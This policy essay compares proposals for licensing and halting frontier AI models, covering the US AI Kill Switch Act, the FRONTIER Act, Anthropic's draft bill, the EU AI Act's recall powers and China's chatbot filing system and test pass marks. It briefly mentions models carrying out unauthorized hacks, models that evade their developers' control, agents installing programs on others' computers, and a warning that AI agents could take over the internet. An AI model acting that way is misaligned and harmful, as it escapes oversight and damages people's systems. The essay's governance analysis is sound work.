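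Lieu argued in August that the power was urgent because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter quoted by Lieu's office, compared the bill to a car's brakes and predicted that developers able to stop their agents would release products faster. His argument gives companies a good reason to have an off switch, but it hardly addresses when a government official should be able to use it.

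Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that developers would owe a *duty of care*, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. A power to block release would apply earlier than the shutdown order in the AI Kill Switch Act, but its usefulness depends on who would judge a model unsafe and by what test.

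### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill in Congress. The draft requires a judge's order and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk must also be imminent and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

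Besides the halt power, the draft bill would require safety frameworks, transparency reports, independent evaluation and whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. It would also override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The two texts support that ranking. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act alone, at least for 45 days, and could also act against AI help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are not on the list of risks in Anthropic's draft.

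The draft also looks narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a power over models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. A risk can be significant without being imminent. Anthropic says the bill represents its June framework, and Anthropic (2026) had said it was more confident in some parts of that framework than others. But the company has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, having lost the use of its two best models because of one official's letter.

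A judge would make it harder for officials to stop a model out of political spite, because they would have to show evidence to someone they cannot dismiss. But judges can disagree. MeriTalk reports that in Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk, a California judge issued a preliminary injunction, while a federal appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. Sending every case to one court, as both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would, avoids such conflicts but makes that court very powerful.

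Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so going to court need not be slow. Expertise is the bigger difficulty, because a judge has no technical staff and may have to choose between two experts on a question that neither can fully answer. Congress could let an official halt a model for seven days and then require a judge's approval to extend the halt. Seven days would be enough to repeat a jailbreak test, and much shorter than the 45 days a company could wait under the FRONTIER Act.

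### Whether an imminent risk is too late

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both set the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* calls this a high standard and notes that a company the law would regulate wrote it. Business Today adds that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused harm on that scale. Officials would therefore have to predict a disaster much worse than anything so far and show that it was imminent.

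Waiting until harm is imminent to suspend a license would be too late for some dangers. Suppose that in March a model gives a terrorist group a working method for making a pathogen, and the group needs eight months to produce it. The deaths are imminent in November, but turning the model off then would not prevent them. The government would have had to act before March, when it could show only that the model was able to give such help.

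The Boeing 737 MAX shows the same problem with a risk that officials had estimated. After the first crash, an FAA analysis found that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades if Boeing did not fix the software. Few people would call a risk of one crash every few years imminent. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

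A threshold based on a single incident also misses harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate attacks that cost $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Read literally, this means the risk has to be present now, but the harm could be a year away. Amodei warned in September that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. On the literal reading, a Secretary who believed him could act immediately. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and strike down the Secretary's order, so Congress should say which meaning it intends.

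The case for a high threshold is that officials can misuse a low one. Every current model has some jailbreak, so a Secretary who could halt any model with "a security weakness" could halt any model he chose, then lift the order in exchange for promises. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) criticized the administration for reaching for "ever more drastic levers of state power" without a coherent strategy. A threshold of 50 casualties at least requires an official to describe a specific disaster, and a court can later examine that description.

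Both sides have a point because the bills use one threshold for very different orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk even to make a company keep a monitor switched on. Here is an illustrative calculation. Shutting down a popular model costs its customers $10 million a day, or $300 million over 30 days, while turning off one risky feature costs $15 million. If either order would completely prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster in those 30 days exceeds these figures:

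| Order lasting 30 days | Cost | $1 billion disaster | $50 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off one feature | $15 million | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Shut down the model | $300 million | 30% | 0.6% |

A standard strict enough for a shutdown is therefore about 20 times too strict for the smaller order. A better law would keep the high threshold for a complete shutdown but let officials impose narrow, short-term restrictions based on modest evidence, with published reasons. This would also reduce the opportunity for abuse, because an official with a grudge could do much less damage by turning off one feature than by shutting down the whole system.

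### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act already works somewhat like this. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model.

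The EU AI Act oddly sets a more precise test for the milder measure. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if there is serious concern about that risk, but it can ask for a model to be withdrawn whenever that is necessary and appropriate. A developer that thinks the Commission has gone too far can challenge it in the EU's courts.

Before asking for any measure, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, much like a license condition.

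A developer that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million, which equals 60 days of maximum fines for defying an order under the FRONTIER Act. Tying the fine to revenue also makes it meaningful for companies of very different sizes.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model or fined a developer under these powers by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the powers work, because they were only four months old and early requests for information need not be public. The first serious case will probably show whether the Commission is willing to take a popular American product off the European market, and how the US government would react.

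### What withdrawal cannot do

Withdrawing a license achieves least after a developer has published the model's weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights a year earlier. The order would also cover models trained on the restricted model's output if they were developed after the order, but it would still bind only the same parties. Officials would have lost control of the model itself, though they could ask websites to remove the weights and could warn likely victims.

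If a hosted model's agents have installed programs on other people's computers, those programs may keep running and causing damage after the developer turns the model off. The developer needs records of what the agents did so that it can find the programs and help the computers' owners remove them.

Suspending a license is also difficult because customers depend on the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer in June. Access did not return until July 1. A company that used the models to write advertisements could wait that long, but a hospital that used one to check prescriptions might not. The more customers like the hospital a model has, the more reluctant a regulator will be to suspend it, even when suspension is warranted.

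The AI Kill Switch Act partly anticipates this. In writing its rules, the department would have to consider requiring developers to prepare responses that match the severity of a risk, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. A licensing regulator could turn these ideas into a fixed sequence:

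| Stage | What the developer does | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Accepts no new customers and adds no features | Early signs that a limit has been exceeded |
| Restrict | Turns off the risky function, except for approved users | A confirmed fault in one function |
| Fall back | Moves customers to an earlier licensed version | A fault throughout the new version |
| Shut down | Stops the model and keeps its weights and records | A severe danger that nothing else contains |

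Each stage gives customers time to prepare for the next and gives the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. In an emergency, though, the regulator should be able to go directly to the last stage.

A fallback works only if someone has prepared it, so each license could require the developer to keep its previous model ready for six months after replacing it and to rehearse the switch once a year. The developer would need only enough computers to keep serving critical services. If Larch's customers run a million tasks a day and hospitals, utilities and emergency services account for 4% of them, Larch needs spare capacity for 40,000 a day. The regulator would also have to test the fallback, because a jailbreak that works on the new model may work on the old one. Customers whose failure could endanger lives should also have a second supplier, in case Larch loses its license as a company.

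Large US banks have a similar duty to file "living wills", plans for closing down without causing a wider financial crisis. An AI developer's plan could name its essential customers, explain how they would get their data out and say who would guard the weights. Investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong, and the weights are still valuable to thieves even when nobody is allowed to use the model.

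The plan should also cover how the model could return to the market. In February 2005 the makers of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Many patients had no equally good alternative. In June 2006 the FDA allowed sales to resume, but only to patients who enrolled in a program that monitored them for the infection.

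## China's filing rules, a permission system in force

China already requires companies to get clearance for most public AI chatbots before launching them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system and had cleared 1,245 services by October 31, 2026, according to its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*. The system is a large working example of permission before release, but officials mainly check whether a service produces forbidden content, not whether it could help cause a disaster.

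### Which services must file

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation), which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the government if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

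An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The narrower wording seems to have made little difference. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the filing generally applies to all public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products for businesses.

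China's older filing rule for algorithms works like registration. A company that recommends videos, for example, has to file its algorithm within ten working days after its service starts. Generative AI services need this filing and a second one for the model, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".

Scholars disagree about whether the second filing amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan writes that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, because officials test models before launch and can keep them offline.

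The "filing" label still matters to applicants because Chinese law on formal permits sets deadlines and requires written reasons for a refusal. The Interim Measures set no deadline for clearing a model, do not mention reasons, and do not provide for approval by default.

### From application to filing number

The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large Model Filing and Registration* describes six steps:

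1. The company contacts the cyberspace office of its province and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form calls for.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for officials.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If it passes, they send the application to the CAC. If it fails, the company corrects the documents or changes the model and tries again.
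6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

A company's filing includes its security assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also get one set of test accounts with the company's content filter on and another with it off, so they can see whether the model is safe by itself or depends on the filter. A regulator of frontier models should ask for both sets of accounts.

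The CAC publishes the names of cleared services every two months or so. Each service must display its model's name and filing number where users can see them.

A company that builds an application on someone else's cleared model, without changing the model, registers with the provincial office and does not have to submit a security assessment. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, warns that changing the model's weights will probably require a full filing.

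### The pass marks

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how companies should assess their services. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are violations of other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

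The company has to write its own bank of test questions and update it at least once a month. It then draws random samples from the bank.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
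| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third test covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every political question. The standard also requires people to check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data and find 98% acceptable.

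Here is an example with two hypothetical chatbots, Plum and Willow, which meet all the other requirements:

| Result | Needed to pass | Plum | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers out of 1,000, checked by people | At least 900 | 930 | 960 |
| Safe answers out of 1,000, checked by software | At least 900 | 945 | 970 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 288 | 297 |
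| Refusals out of 300 questions it should answer | No more than 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Outcome | | Pass | Fail |

Willow does better than Plum on the first three tests but fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. Suppose its developer retrains it to refuse less often, and it now refuses 12 of the questions it should answer but only 282 of the 300 it should refuse. It fails again, because 282 is only 94% of 300. A company may need several rounds of retraining to pass both refusal tests.

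The 90% pass mark is an average, which would be a serious flaw in a test for catastrophic risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on inciting ethnic hatred, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give forbidden answers to all 25 and still score 97.5%. A licensing regulator would need a separate pass mark for each severe danger, with enough questions on each to keep sampling error small.

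These marks are also less binding than they look, because the standard is a recommended one. CSET, in its introduction, doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable in such a competitive industry. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft the standard, and their own services have to meet it. Officials also run their own tests, and nobody outside the process knows exactly what they ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the main concern was content.

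### How many services have filed and how long they wait

The next table combines the CAC's latest figures with earlier ones from MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

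| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 | |
| August 2024 | 190 | |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings rose during 2026, from 48 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) to 133 in September and October. ABC Color points out that these are not counts of models or companies. One company can file several services, and an assistant in a Mercedes-Benz car counts as one filing, as does a national chatbot.

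Waiting times are less certain. Beijing's government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The government has some interest in making the process sound quick. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor with some interest in making it sound difficult, estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three for a registration.

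If reviews take two to four months, the latest pace of about 66 filings a month means that roughly 130 to 270 eventually successful applications are under review at any time. The monthly figure is about seven times the nine releases that a US licensing agency might have to review. China has therefore shown that a government can screen many AI services before release, but not that it could review them deeply at that rate, since asking a chatbot a few thousand questions takes much less expertise than finding out whether it can break into a power grid.

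A large industry has also grown under the system. MERICS blames heavy regulation for the late start of China's chatbots, but the market soon became crowded, and by June 2026 more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI. The industry might have grown faster without the filings, so its growth is evidence only that requiring permission in advance doesn't have to stop AI development.

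### Rejections and differences between provinces

Nobody outside the government knows how many applications fail, because the CAC publishes only the successes. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change its model and try again, though some may keep trying for a long time. The Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024 and found that about 45% had filed successfully. The other 55% were not necessarily all rejected, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have intended to offer them to the public.

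Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* quotes an employee of an unnamed company in Hangzhou whose model failed its first review. The employee said that a CAC team came to the office and failed the model for reasons that were "not very clear". The company consulted its colleagues and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. One anonymous account proves little about the average case, but it shows why applicants need written reasons. A company that doesn't know why it failed will probably make its model refuse more than the rules require.

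Practice also seems to vary between provinces. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said they only forward documents to the CAC. Under the Guangzhou guide, the province does its own testing, so both accounts may be true in different places. In January 2026 Beijing had about 30% of the country's filings, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Many leading AI companies are based there, so this share doesn't prove that Beijing's officials are more lenient. However, the city's one-on-one guidance gives local companies an advantage if other provinces don't offer it. A country that lets regional offices screen applications should publish each office's waiting times and failure rates.

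### After a service is cleared

Officials can inspect a cleared service and demand information about its training data and algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it, retrain the model and report the problem. For violations that other laws don't cover, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

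Model updates get less scrutiny. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already listed. Developers must have updated many more than one model in those two months, so most updates probably go ahead without a new government review.

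The government also has to find companies that never filed. Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025* reports that a national campaign that year targeted unfiled models, among other abuses. *AI Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of another campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July 2026. That is over six times the combined number of filed services and registered applications in October. Some of the 14,000 may have filed properly and broken other rules, but a licensing regulator still needs investigators as well as reviewers.

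### What a frontier license could borrow

The two routes are the most useful part of the system, and they could reduce the workload that ControlAI's proposed application license would create. Provincial offices used the simpler route for 224 applications in September and October.

China's system also has a large gap, because it regulates services but largely not the models behind them. The Interim Measures contain no provisions on publishing weights. A Chinese developer can apparently post a powerful model for anyone to download without filing, as long as it offers no service to the mainland public. A company that later builds a public chatbot on those weights has to get clearance for the chatbot.

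This arrangement makes much more sense for censorship than for catastrophic risks. A person who runs a model privately and reads a forbidden answer has not spread it to the public, and officials can act if he posts it. But one person with a private copy could use it to attack a hospital or design a pathogen. The exemption for internal use has the same weakness, because a breach like the one at Hugging Face would have happened before any duty to file.

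China has more control over models that run on phones. The CAC cleared the first seven such services in July 2026, including those of Apple, Huawei and Samsung, according to Yesky's *Seven On-Phone Generative AI Services from Apple, Huawei, Samsung and Other Brands Complete Filing*. The national standard requires users to activate these models through official channels and companies to update the safeguards whenever the phone is online. These requirements work because the phone maker still controls the software, unlike a developer that has published its weights.

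The filing system also shows the risk of political control. Anderljung and colleagues feared that governments might abuse the power to refuse licenses, and in China political content is among the first things a model is tested on. China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, so the filings extended an existing policy. But a phrase as vague as "public opinion properties" would let officials in any country decide which services need their approval. A safety license should instead name the dangerous abilities it covers.

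### Steps toward testing for severe risks

The national standard lists 31 risks, none of which explicitly mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Officials could treat instructions for a bomb as "endangering national security" or as content that other laws prohibit. But the tests would only show whether the model gives such instructions when asked, not whether it has the skill to carry out an attack. An early draft of the technical document behind the standard mentioned long-term risks, including biological weapons and deception by AI, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

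Other Chinese rules have moved somewhat closer to severe risks. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI that stresses ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks. A month earlier, the committee responsible for the standard published an emergency guide that sorts incidents into four levels. Providers must immediately report the more serious ones if, for example, they happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. But Mondaq's examples of incidents are violations of socialist values and large data leaks, and a single dangerous act by an AI agent might not meet either threshold.

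The most relevant change is a set of draft rules on research ethics that the industry ministry and other agencies published in August 2025. Certain AI projects that pass an initial ethics review would need a second review by outside experts. These include systems that make highly autonomous decisions, steer public opinion, or merge people with machines. The second review would apply to research and development, so it could cover a dangerous project long before anyone offered it to the public. However, it would depend on expert judgment, with no pass marks like those for chatbots.

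In July 2026, rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect, and China's main economic planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law. Such a law could require tests for hacking or weapons abilities, including for models whose weights are published. For now, a Chinese company can get a filing number without showing that it has run either test.
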